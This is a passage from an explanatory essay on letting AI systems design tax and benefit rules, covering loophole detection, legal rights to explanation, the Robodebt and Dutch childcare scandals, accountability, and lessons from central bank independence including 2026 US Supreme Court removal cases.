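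The researchers used a simple test for loopholes: they compared company structures that did business in the same countries with the same revenue there, so profit after tax should have been roughly the same for all of them. Instead, it varied a great deal, with sharp jumps between groups of structures. The most profitable group relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law, which exposed the Dutch part of the scheme.

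The prototype rediscovered a famous scheme in a small set of laws that the researchers had selected, which is much easier than finding an unknown one in a whole tax code. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (August 2025) set language models the harder task of inventing schemes. None consistently produced schemes that worked, but one came up with a tax strategy, apparently for the first time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so tax authorities and tax advisers can probably expect better results today.

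Tools like these weaken the case for very simple rules, because a ministry could accept a longer law if software had searched it for loopholes. They are much less useful for opaque rules. Fratrič and colleagues could trace the extra profit to particular provisions, which a parliament can repeal. A neural network has no such provisions, so the ministry would have to retrain it and hope the new version didn't create another loophole.

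A short list of tax rates wouldn't have stopped the Dutch Sandwich, an avoidance scheme that exploited rules about where companies owe tax and on what. Fratrič and colleagues criticise simulations such as the AI Economist for leaving out clever avoidance altogether. If parliament restricts the AI designer to seven tax brackets but leaves 900 pages of law on what counts as income, taxpayers will base most of their tax planning on those 900 pages.

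### Who chooses the rule class

Restricting an AI designer to a class of rules limits who can benefit before the search for the best rule begins. If the class contains only income tax brackets, the designer can't give someone who spends a third of her income on a wheelchair and a carer a lower tax rate than others with the same income, however much weight the objective gives her. If the top bracket starts at £200,000, a surgeon who earns more than that will face the same marginal rate as a billionaire.

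Choosing which facts a rule may use has similar effects. When Bearth and colleagues added their fairness requirement to the Swiss decision trees, the average chance of employment fell only slightly, but some people got a better programme and others a worse one. The average does not show these changes, which mostly affected people who already had a weak position in the job market.

A penalty for complexity can be especially hard on small groups. Suppose a benefit rule has six conditions and scores 100 for performance, and the penalty per condition, λ, is 2. Its fitness is 100 − 12 = 88. Two more conditions would let it recognise people who care for a disabled relative, and would raise its performance to 103. Its fitness would then be 103 − 16 = 87, so the designer would leave the carers out. If λ were 1, the rule's fitness would be 94 without the extra conditions and 95 with them, so the designer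 would include the carers. If the same two conditions helped ten times as many people, the gain in performance would easily exceed the penalty at either value of λ.

Programmers would normally choose λ by trying a few values, as the bridge researchers did. For a tax or a benefit, parliament should make this choice, or at least see how each value would affect groups like the carers. As with inequality aversion, the ministry could publish results side by side for a tax with seven brackets, one with seven brackets and a disability allowance, and one with no restrictions. If the unrestricted tax scored only slightly higher, parliament would have little reason to accept a rule it couldn't read. If it did much better for disabled people, their organisations could ask for a readable rule that included whatever information about them the network had used.

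## How can people challenge a rule that an AI designed?

A readable rule helps people see what is wrong with it, but they also need someone with the power to correct it. The dentist could have three different complaints about her tax. The agency may have counted a loan from her brother as income, the schedule may be unlawful or unfair to some group, or the ministry may have told the AI policy designer to maximise the wrong thing.

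| Complaint | Who can act on it | What the challenger needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The agency misapplied the rule to her | The tax agency, then a tribunal | The facts the agency used, the rule, and how they produced her bill |
| The rule is unlawful or unfair | A court if it is unlawful, otherwise parliament | The legal limits on the rule, its effects on different groups, and the reasons for it |
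| The objective is wrong | Parliament, and voters at the next election | The objective, the weights it implies, and the schedules that other objectives would produce |

Most of what lawyers call the right to explanation helps only with misapplied rules.

### Explanations of individual decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, bans software from making significant decisions about people on its own unless the person has explicitly agreed, a contract makes the decision necessary, or a law authorises it. A tax agency would normally rely on a law, which must include suitable safeguards. According to Recital 71, an explanatory note to the GDPR, these should include human intervention, an explanation, and a chance for the person to give her view and challenge the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Governments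 can restrict some of these rights by law to protect tax collection, within limits.

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on who must explain a decision and how. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

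The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it, as A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR* explains.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what an explanation must contain. A phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. But the information the credit agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The CJEU ruled that she could demand an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

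The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that in such cases a company must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not apply a law that normally denied people access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

Suppose the loan from the dentist's brother was £5,000. If the agency tells her she would have owed £2,200 less without that £5,000, she knows what to appeal against, but she still doesn't know why her rate is 44 percent. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions for Article 22 to apply, one of which is that someone has made a decision about an individual. An AI policy designer that searches for a tax schedule makes no decision about the dentist in particular, even though the schedule determines her rate.

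The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human took part. Article 86, reproduced in *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets people ask an organisation what role an AI system played in a decision about them and what the decision's main elements were. The decision must have significant effects that they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Designing tax schedules isn't on the list. An AI that designed a benefit formula probably wouldn't count either, because it wouldn't assess any particular claimant.

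It is not entirely clear whether people can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which regulate high-risk systems, will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX, however, so its start date apparently hasn't changed.

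But the delayed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duty of AI providers to give users the information needed to explain a decision. An organisation that doesn't want to explain itself could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Courts may have to decide whether that is correct.

### Reviewing a general rule

The law has long given people more protection against decisions about them than against general rules. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the US Supreme Court held that landowners were entitled to a hearing before the city charged them for paving a street. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), the Court held that Denver property owners were not entitled to individual hearings when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 percent. The Court reasoned that a government can't hear everyone before it makes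 a rule for a whole city, and that people are protected instead by their power over those who make the rule.

When a US agency makes a general rule, public comment partly replaces a hearing. Courts generally expect the agency to disclose the important data behind its proposal, respond to significant objections and explain its choice. Under *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, a court can set the rule aside if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Judges check whether the agency's reasons connect the facts to its choice, but they do not make the choice themselves.

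The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies could use machine learning to make rules and still meet these requirements. An algorithm needs a precisely stated objective, so officials can publish the objective and show how it serves the purpose that Congress set. They can also describe the data, how they built the system and how they tested it. In a later article, Coglianese and Lehr argued that American law mainly requires agencies to give the public reasons for what they do, rather than let it see everything they do, and that courts tend to defer to agencies on technical questions.

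Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron questioned that deference in 2021. They argued that legislatures give agencies power because officials have expertise and can adapt to circumstances, so agencies weaken the case for that power when they hand decisions to software they don't understand. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger pointed out in 2019 that agencies often acquire software through ordinary procurement, so the policy choices built into it may never go out for public comment.

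Coglianese and Lehr are probably right about what a careful agency could do. An agency that published its objective, its simulator's assumptions and the searches it discarded would give judges more to examine than many human rule-makers do. But a high score in the simulator wouldn't be enough to justify the rule. If nobody included tax evasion in the simulator, for example, the agency may have ignored an important aspect of the problem.

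If parliament passes the tax schedule as a law, as in the imaginary country, this kind of review doesn't apply. Parliaments usually don't have to give reasons for their laws, and in many countries a court can strike down a tax law only if it breaches the constitution.

Germany's Constitutional Court has sometimes demanded more. In 2010 it ruled that the standard rates of the country's main benefit for unemployed people were unconstitutional because parliament had not worked them out in a comprehensible way, though it did not find them obviously too low. For instance, parliament had set the rate for younger children at 60 percent of an adult's without studying what children need. The court gave parliament until the end of that year to produce new rates. A court that applied this test to an AI-designed benefit would want parliament to explain why it trusted the simulator.

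### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Officials, not an AI, chose the scheme's rule, and fairly simple software applied it.

The benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't provide other evidence, the system used income averaging, which spread the annual income evenly over the period of work, often the whole year.

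Suppose a student received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for half the year while earning nothing, then left benefits and earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$100. She was entitled to every payment. But her annual income of A$26,000 averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have reduced her benefit by A$450. Over the 13 fortnights when she received it, averaging gives her a debt of A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

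*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, points out that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the department treated the averaged figure as good enough unless recipients could show otherwise, and the scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Someone who received a letter in 2016 might therefore need payslips from a job she had left five years before.

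People who appealed could win. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes many decisions in which a tribunal rejected averaging, but the scheme continued. Each decision dealt with one person's debt, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public, but it didn't, so it could keep sending letters to other people after losing a case.

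Heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 didn't stop the scheme either. The government kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, the month the Federal Court ruled against it in a test case.

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It wrongly collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), an average of about A$2,000 each. In 2020 it settled with victims for A$1.2 billion, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

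The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and was struck by how little interest there seemed to have been in whether it was lawful. *'Crude and cruel'*, from The Daily Aus, reports that she also accused officials of dishonesty and of colluding to hide the scheme's illegality. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), from the legal blog barnoldlaw, notes damning comments on two watchdogs, the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. The report's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making.

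Robodebt's rule was so simple that anyone could have followed the arithmetic. Its victims mostly lacked a way to challenge the rule itself, and not only their own debts, before someone who would stop it. Tribunals could help by reporting repeated errors to a body that can suspend a rule. The EU's AI Act would probably not have helped, because it isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

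An AI policy designer could easily make the same mistake. If each person in its simulator earned the same amount every fortnight, averaging would look like a cheap and accurate way to recover overpayments, and nothing in the simulation would reveal the problem.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay a whole year's childcare benefit over small mistakes. Software that learned from past cases helped select which applications to check, and nationality was one of the factors it used. But people had decided to require full repayment. Australian tribunals had rejected income averaging in individual cases, but Dutch parents often lost their appeals because judges accepted the repayment rule, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the scandal in December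 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

### A duty to explain to everyone

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that officials owe explanations of their decisions primarily to the whole political community. If officials have to explain a decision only to the people it affects, they can satisfy each person who complains without changing the rule.

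Lazar starts from the idea that power over other people threatens their freedom, equality and ability to govern themselves, even when it produces good results. This power is legitimate only if those who hold it use it properly and have a right to use it, which for Lazar comes from democratic authorisation. But people can't meaningfully authorise power, limit it or take it back if they can't tell how officials are using it. Lazar's publicity requirement is therefore that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to work out whether officials are using their power properly.

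Lazar illustrates this with a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record of their names. One of them tells a passer-by to pick up some litter. The passer-by has no way to find out whether this person is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town meant to give the constables authority but failed.

Under the publicity requirement, citizens need to know what rules and evidence officials used, whether they treated similar people alike, and which people made the important choices. The government doesn't have to explain every calculation inside a neural network. Citizens also need to know how robust the result is. Suppose the imaginary ministry found two tax schedules with almost the same score but top rates of 41 and 50 percent. If it published only the first, citizens would think the search had determined the top rate, when an official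 had picked it.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) similarly argues that opacity makes a system less legitimate, however accurate it is, but that the public needs understandable reasons for the overall framework more than a detailed explanation of each output.

Lazar also discusses the instrumentalists' comparison with patients who prefer a treatment that works to one they understand. He points out that doctors can test treatments in trials, but governments often can't test a policy that way.

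Other philosophers deny that people must be able to tell whether a government is legitimate. If legitimacy depends on complicated facts, such as a system's effects over fifty years, a government might have the right to rule even though ordinary citizens couldn't confirm it. This is a serious objection to making publicity part of the definition of legitimacy. It is a weaker objection to Lazar's practical argument, because citizens who can't tell how officials use their power will struggle to correct them. For example, Australians whose own benefits were never in question had a reason to object to Robodebt, since the government was acting unlawfully in their name, but they couldn't read the tribunal decisions that showed it was unlawful.

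### Challenging the objective

Someone who thinks the objective is wrong has to persuade politicians to change it, because no tribunal will order parliament to, for example, raise inequality aversion from 1 to 1.4. One taxpayer has little chance of persuading them alone.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that groups need the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and information from independent sources to challenge powerful institutions effectively. They write mainly about AI companies, but the same conditions apply to challenging a finance ministry. Voting isn't enough, because most people may not notice a harm that only a small group experiences.

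Carers for disabled relatives, for example, might believe that the objective ignores unpaid care. Their organisation could propose another objective, but the ministry could reply that it had already tried that one and the resulting tax raised too little money. The carers couldn't check this without the simulator. Parliament could fund an independent office to run searches on behalf of outside groups and publish the results. The carers could then offer members of parliament an alternative tax schedule rather than only a complaint about the ministry's.

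### Who answers when a rule goes wrong

Suppose the new tax raises £4 billion less than the ministry promised because the simulator assumed that nobody hides income. The ministry blames the contractor that built the simulator. The contractor replies that the ministry approved the assumption, and that the simulated taxpayers ran on a language model that another company updated halfway through the project. Members of parliament say they relied on the ministry.

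Each of them is responsible for something, but they shouldn't all answer to the same people.

| Who | What they answer for | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | The objective, the limits on the rule class and the vote to adopt the rule | Voters, and courts where the constitution allows |
| Ministry and tax agency | The simulator's assumptions, the choice of contractor, testing and the application of the rule | Parliament, auditors, courts and taxpayers |
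| Contractor | Faulty code, and any assumptions or failed tests it did not disclose | The ministry |
| Model supplier | Accurate information about the model and warnings about changes to it | The contractor, the ministry and regulators |

The ministry should answer for the missing £4 billion even if the contractor made the mistake, because the ministry chose the contractor and asked parliament to trust the forecast. It can then claim compensation under the contract. A taxpayer shouldn't have to work out which company caused her problem before she can complain. The ruling on the humanities grants that DOGE cancelled supports this approach, since the court held the government responsible for the tool and criterion it had chosen.

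But the ministry can answer only if it has the necessary information. If its contract lets the supplier keep the model's details secret, taxpayers could face the same problem as the woman in the SCHUFA case, where one organisation was unable to explain and the other was unwilling. The ministry should therefore secure access to that information before it buys the software.

Lazar also asks for an audit trail that shows who made each decision and who authorised them to make it, all the way back to the public. He worries about subcontractors who adapt the law without the authority to do so when they turn it into software. An audit trail would show, for example, whether an official had approved a programmer's decision that simulated workers can't hide income.

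Even a clear record doesn't guarantee that anyone faces consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct over Robodebt, but it could not penalise those who had already left.

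## What does central bank independence teach about delegating to AI?

In most democracies, voters can't remove the people who set interest rates. The law gives a central bank a goal, such as stable prices, and shields its officials from day-to-day politics with long terms and job security. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, calls this delegation with insulation. Central bank independence is the obvious precedent for letting an AI policy designer set tax rates, because it already lets unelected experts make decisions that put some people out of work. But economists' reason for recommending independent central banks applies only partly to taxes.

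### Why a government might tie its own hands

Imagine a government that dislikes inflation but would also like the economy to produce more than it normally does. Each year it chooses the inflation rate that makes this loss as small as possible:

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation in percent, y is output in percent above normal, k is how far above normal the government would like output to be, and λ is how much it cares about output compared with inflation. Output rises only when inflation takes people by surprise:

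y = π − πᵉ

The term πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. If prices rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper for firms, so they hire more people.

By the time the government acts, workers have signed their contracts, so it takes πᵉ as given. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives π + λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0, or:

π = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ)

Let λ be 0.5 and k be 4. If people expect no inflation, the government's best choice is 1.33 percent, which raises output by 1.33 percent. The next year people expect 1.33 percent, and the government's best choice rises to 1.78. This continues until inflation matches what people expect. Putting πᵉ = π into the formula gives π = λk, which is 2 percent. At that point y is zero, so the country has 2 percent inflation with no gain in output.

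| People expect | The government | Inflation | Output against normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | keeps inflation at zero | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| 0% | surprises them | 1.33% | +1.33% | 2.67 |
| 2% | inflates as expected | 2% | 0% | 6 |
| 2% | keeps inflation at zero | 0% | −2% | 9 |

The government would prefer a loss of 4 to a loss of 6, but it can't achieve that by promising zero inflation. If people believed the promise, the government would gain by breaking it, so people don't believe it. If the government kept the promise anyway, wages would rise by 2 percent while prices stayed the same, and firms would lay people off.

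Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this kind of trap in 1977 and called it time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best in advance but the government will want to drop it once people have acted on it. Robert Barro and David Gordon worked out the inflation case in 1983. They also showed that a government might resist the temptation to create surprise inflation if it cared enough about its reputation, because one surprise would raise people's inflation expectations for years.

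The government in this model already picks the best available inflation rate every year. If a finance ministry replaced its economists with an AI that was much better at optimising, and changed nothing else, including the objective, inflation would still be 2 percent.

### Another person or another objective

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. If her λ is 0.2, inflation settles at 0.8 percent instead of 2. But if energy prices jump and output falls by 3 percent, not counting any boost from surprise inflation, she does less to cushion the fall than the government would. Rogoff therefore advised against choosing someone who cares only about inflation.

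The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, thought that real central bankers had a simpler way out, which was to stop aiming for more output than the economy normally produces. In the model, that means setting k to zero:

| Who sets policy | Usual inflation | Inflation after the energy shock | Output after the energy shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government (λ = 0.5, k = 4) | 2% | 3% | −2% |
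| Rogoff's banker (λ = 0.2, k = 4) | 0.8% | 1.3% | −2.5% |
| Official who aims for normal output (λ = 0.5, k = 0) | 0% | 1% | −2% |

The official in the bottom row cushions the shock as well as the government does and never causes needless inflation. A programmer could give an AI policy designer the same objective in a few seconds. But the government still wants k to be 4, and if it can have the number changed back before the next election, people will expect it to do so. The commitment therefore depends on who can edit the objective and hardly at all on how good the optimiser is.

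Economists distinguish two kinds of central bank independence, following a 1994 paper by Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer. A central bank with goal independence chooses its own aim, while one with only instrument independence chooses how to pursue an aim set by someone else. Parliament could give an AI policy designer instrument independence by fixing the objective and letting the rates it chooses take effect without a further vote. The imaginary parliament also votes on the rates, so it has given the AI neither kind.

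### Does independence lower inflation?

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Countries with independent banks had no worse growth or unemployment, so independence seemed to lower inflation without harming either.

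Central bank independence may not be the reason that countries with independent central banks have had lower inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a public that fears inflation will probably both demand an independent bank and put up with high interest rates. Adam Posen argued that a strong financial industry, which loses from inflation, could explain both the independence law and the low inflation. New Zealand passed an independence law in 1989, but most of the fall in its inflation from a peak of more than 15 percent came before the law took effect.

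A central bank can also be more or less independent in practice than it is in law. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence had no clear link with inflation in developing countries, though inflation was higher where governors lost their jobs often. That second link is hard to interpret too, because high inflation can lead to a governor's dismissal. In a 2020 study of 118 developing countries, however, Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez found lower inflation where the law gave the bank more independence.

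Some of the better evidence on causation comes from Britain. In May 1997 a new government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates. Within weeks, bond prices implied lower inflation for the coming years, and public attitudes can't have changed that fast. But the government was only days old, so investors may have been reacting partly to its other plans.

Central bank independence probably reduces inflation, but how much depends on the politics around it. Tax policy offers no comparable evidence because parliaments still set the rates themselves.

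### Tucker's conditions

Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks the economic argument isn't enough to make a central bank legitimate. Economists tend to imagine a well-meaning planner, whereas constitutions exist because rulers may not mean well. He starts from the long struggle in which parliaments won the right to approve taxes. A government that can create money can bypass them, since surprise inflation reduces the real value of its debts and works like a tax they never approved. Tucker concludes that elected ministers are the least suitable people to hold this power. Parliament should give it to a separate body but be able to change that body's mandate or take the power back.

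On this view, central bank independence protects parliament's control of taxation, which makes it an awkward precedent for AI-set taxes. If a finance ministry ran the AI policy designer and the AI's tax rates took effect automatically, parliament would lose that control.

Tucker also sets conditions for delegating power to officials who are insulated from politics. The legislature must decide the purpose and state an objective that outsiders can monitor. "Inflation of 2 percent a year" meets this condition, but "price stability and full employment over the medium term" doesn't, because almost any result could count as success. The officials must give public reasons for their decisions, explain exceptions carefully, and announce changes to their principles in advance.

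Legislators must also understand what they have delegated. Tucker separates two kinds of accountability. The bank answers to the legislature for how it does its job, and legislators answer to the public for designing the arrangement and keeping it. Legislators who don't understand the arrangement can't ask the bank useful questions or explain to voters what they delegated.

He tests this on proposals to write an interest-rate formula into law. The best-known formula comes from the economist John Taylor:

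interest rate = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

r* is the equilibrium real interest rate, roughly the rate after inflation that would keep the economy at its normal level. With inflation at 4 percent and output at normal, the formula gives an interest rate of 7 percent if r* is 2 percent and 5.5 percent if r* is 0.5 percent. Economists have to estimate r*, and Tucker doubts that legislators could explain it, but he expects they could explain why low and stable inflation is good. So he would have them legislate the goal and leave the interest rate to the central bank.

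The same test gives the opposite answer for an income tax. The instrument is a list of seven rates that any member of parliament can understand and state publicly. The objective is a social welfare function with an inequality aversion of, say, 1.4, which few members could explain unless the ministry turned the welfare weights into examples. A parliament that followed Tucker's reasoning would keep its vote on the rates because it understands them.

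An AI that sets taxes would also be harder to monitor than a central bank. A statistics office publishes inflation every month, and anyone can compare it with the 2 percent target. Welfare has no comparable figure. The ministry could calculate its welfare formula from people's incomes, but if the result fell, it could not tell whether the AI's tax schedule or a recession was to blame without knowing what would have happened under a different schedule. Central bankers have a milder version of this difficulty when they blame energy prices for missing the target, since nobody disputes what the target was, whereas citizens disagree about what a fair tax is.

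Parts of the tax system have goals that are easier to check. Adjusting the bracket thresholds is a far smaller job than designing the tax, and a parliament could tell an AI policy designer to do it so that revenue stays at a fixed share of national income and no income group's average rate moves by more than half a point. An auditor could test within a year or so whether the AI had met those goals.

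### The choices left inside a mandate

Even a numerical target leaves central bankers with a lot to decide. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to go above its target. The Bank tolerated the inflation instead of raising interest rates, arguing that raising them would have increased unemployment by 250,000. Germany's central bank faced a similar choice after reunification, refused to let inflation rise, and caused a deep recession. The philosopher van 't Klooster uses both cases in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* to show that central bankers make political choices.

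He also finds their instructions vaguer than they admit. US law requires the Federal Reserve to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but doesn't specify what to do when these conflict. The European Central Bank must, as a secondary aim, support the EU's general economic policies, which in theory extend to cultural and linguistic diversity. Most central banks interpret such mandates themselves, so even those that call themselves merely instrument-independent have a good deal of control over their goals.

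Central banks' choices have winners and losers. Higher rates help savers and hurt borrowers, and van 't Klooster cites an estimate that a rise of one percentage point reduces American industrial production by 4.3 percent over two years. Since the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, central banks have also bought a much wider range of assets. The European Central Bank has lent to oil and gas companies, carmakers and low-cost airlines, so its officials help decide which industries get cheap credit.

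The economist Paul Samuelson told the US Congress in 1964 that there was no place in American life for a central bank answerable only to its own discretion. Van ’t Klooster takes him to mean that elected governments should always be able to reverse what unelected officials decide. Some countries partly apply this principle through a legal power to overrule the central bank. But van ’t Klooster rejects it, because it would also rule out independent competition authorities and financial regulators, and there aren't enough elected politicians to take every political decision themselves.

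Van ’t Klooster thinks the elected government has to justify delegating. It should weigh the loss of some control over the economy, which he calls economic sovereignty, against the possible gain of better monetary policy, which would help it achieve its wider aims. This standard is more generous than Samuelson's, but van ’t Klooster thinks today's central banks fail it. They became independent when they did little more than set short-term interest rates. They now use many more instruments and pursue more goals, some outside their expertise, under mandates that have hardly changed.

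A government that wanted to let an AI set taxes could borrow this defence, but it would have to show that the AI gets better results by making the decisions than by advising parliament. The history of central banks also suggests that the AI's role could expand without proper review. For example, a ministry might get permission to use the system for seven income tax rates, find that it works well, and extend it to housing benefit and company taxes without anyone asking parliament whether the original reasons for delegating still hold.

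Monetary policy also affects the distribution of income in many ways, some of which have opposite effects, and van 't Klooster notes that it has no clear distributional pattern. A progressive income tax, by contrast, is designed to have one. The complaint that unelected officials are deciding who gains and who loses is a serious objection to some central bank policies, and it would apply to nearly everything an AI tax authority did.

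### Do taxes have a time-inconsistency problem?

Suppose an investor is deciding whether to build a workshop that would earn £100,000 a year. She will build it only if she can keep at least £70,000 a year. The government promises to tax the profit at 20 percent, so she expects to keep £80,000 and builds it. The government could then raise the tax to 60 percent. She would keep running the workshop, because £40,000 a year is better than nothing, and the revenue would triple from £20,000 to £60,000. But if she expects the tax rise, she won't build the workshop, and the government will collect nothing.

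The dentist's years of training are like the workshop, since she can't undo them when her tax goes up. But she chooses her working hours each year after seeing the tax rate, so the government has no earlier promise to break.

A search that starts afresh every four years could easily fall into this trap. Unless the simulated investors remember earlier tax rises, the AI policy designer will favour taxing existing workshops and savings, because such taxes will appear to raise revenue without discouraging investment. Zhang and colleagues' cap on how far a new rule may depart from the old one would limit the damage. Parliaments can also address the problem without an independent body, for example by exempting existing investments from a new tax.

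Most arguments about income tax are conflicts of interest rather than commitment problems. In the inflation model, the government would be better off if it could bind itself, and the 2 percent inflation that results when it can't helps no one. A lower top tax rate helps a dentist but leaves less money for a cleaner's benefits, and they have no shared goal that the government could reach by keeping its word. Insulating a tax schedule from politics would mostly protect whichever side was winning when parliament set the objective.

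Economists have also considered delegating decisions about taxes and redistribution. In 1997 Blinder suggested that Congress might set the broad aims of the tax system and leave the details to independent experts. In 2007 Alesina and Guido Tabellini found that unelected officials are better suited than politicians to technical tasks where ability matters most. For redistribution, the answer was ambiguous and depended on what instructions the officials could be given, but politicians preferred to keep those decisions either way.

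The case for independence is stronger for the simulator than for the tax rates. Ministers of every party are tempted to overestimate what their taxes will raise, and everyone loses when the revenue falls short. Britain set up the Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010 largely to stop ministers controlling official forecasts. It judges what a tax will raise but has no say in what the tax should be. A similar office could control the AI policy designer's assumptions about how people respond to tax, while parliament would still set the objective and vote on the taxes.

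### What would hold an AI to its mandate

An independent central banker can ignore her mandate too, so something has to make her follow it. Tucker complains that much of the work inspired by Kydland and Prescott assumes that someone will stick to the rule. His own answer, which draws on Alesina and Tabellini, is that central bankers want the respect of the public and of other economists, and they earn it by delivering what the legislature asked for. If they care more about this respect than about popularity or their next job, they will resist pressure that a politician facing an election would give in to.

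An AI policy designer has no next job or election to worry about, so in that respect it might keep to a mandate more reliably than a person. But a parliamentary committee can't embarrass it. More importantly, a central banker who receives an improper request can refuse it, resign, or tell a newspaper, while the AI offers no resistance when someone with access to its objective changes k from 0 to 4.

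The officials who run the system could still care about esteem, but using an AI may weaken that motive because they would share the credit for a good tax with the software and could blame it for a bad one. Tucker's argument depends on officials being embarrassed by bad results, and a minister who tells the finance committee that "the search found it" is trying to escape that embarrassment.

Tucker admits that all this works only in a society that still honours officials for doing their duty. His example in 2020 was Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, whom President Trump was repeatedly attacking on Twitter. The pressure has since become much heavier.

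### The Federal Reserve in 2026

In August 2025 Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors on the Federal Reserve's board. By law, governors serve for 14 years unless the president removes them "for cause". Trump cited an allegation that Cook had made false statements on mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the Fed, which she denies. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history.

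The Supreme Court let Cook stay in office while her case continues. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided 5–4 on 29 June, it ruled that courts can review the president's reasons, that "cause" must meet a "substantial threshold", and that she was entitled to notice and a chance to reply. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that if any past misstep could justify a dismissal, governors would vote with this in mind. He left open whether Trump had good cause to remove her. Trump said that the Court had sent the case back on "a strictly procedural basis", according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026).

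On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court took this kind of protection away from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices business practices. By six votes to three, the justices overruled a 1935 precedent and held that the president can fire the agency's commissioners at will, because they issue binding regulations, enforce them and bring lawsuits, all of which count as executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar agencies at will.

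The majority in the Cook case held that the Fed is an exception because it follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, which early Congresses had kept out of the president's control. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in Slaughter, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get an exception, and how closely the Fed must resemble those old banks to keep it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Barrett, who dissented in the Cook case, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

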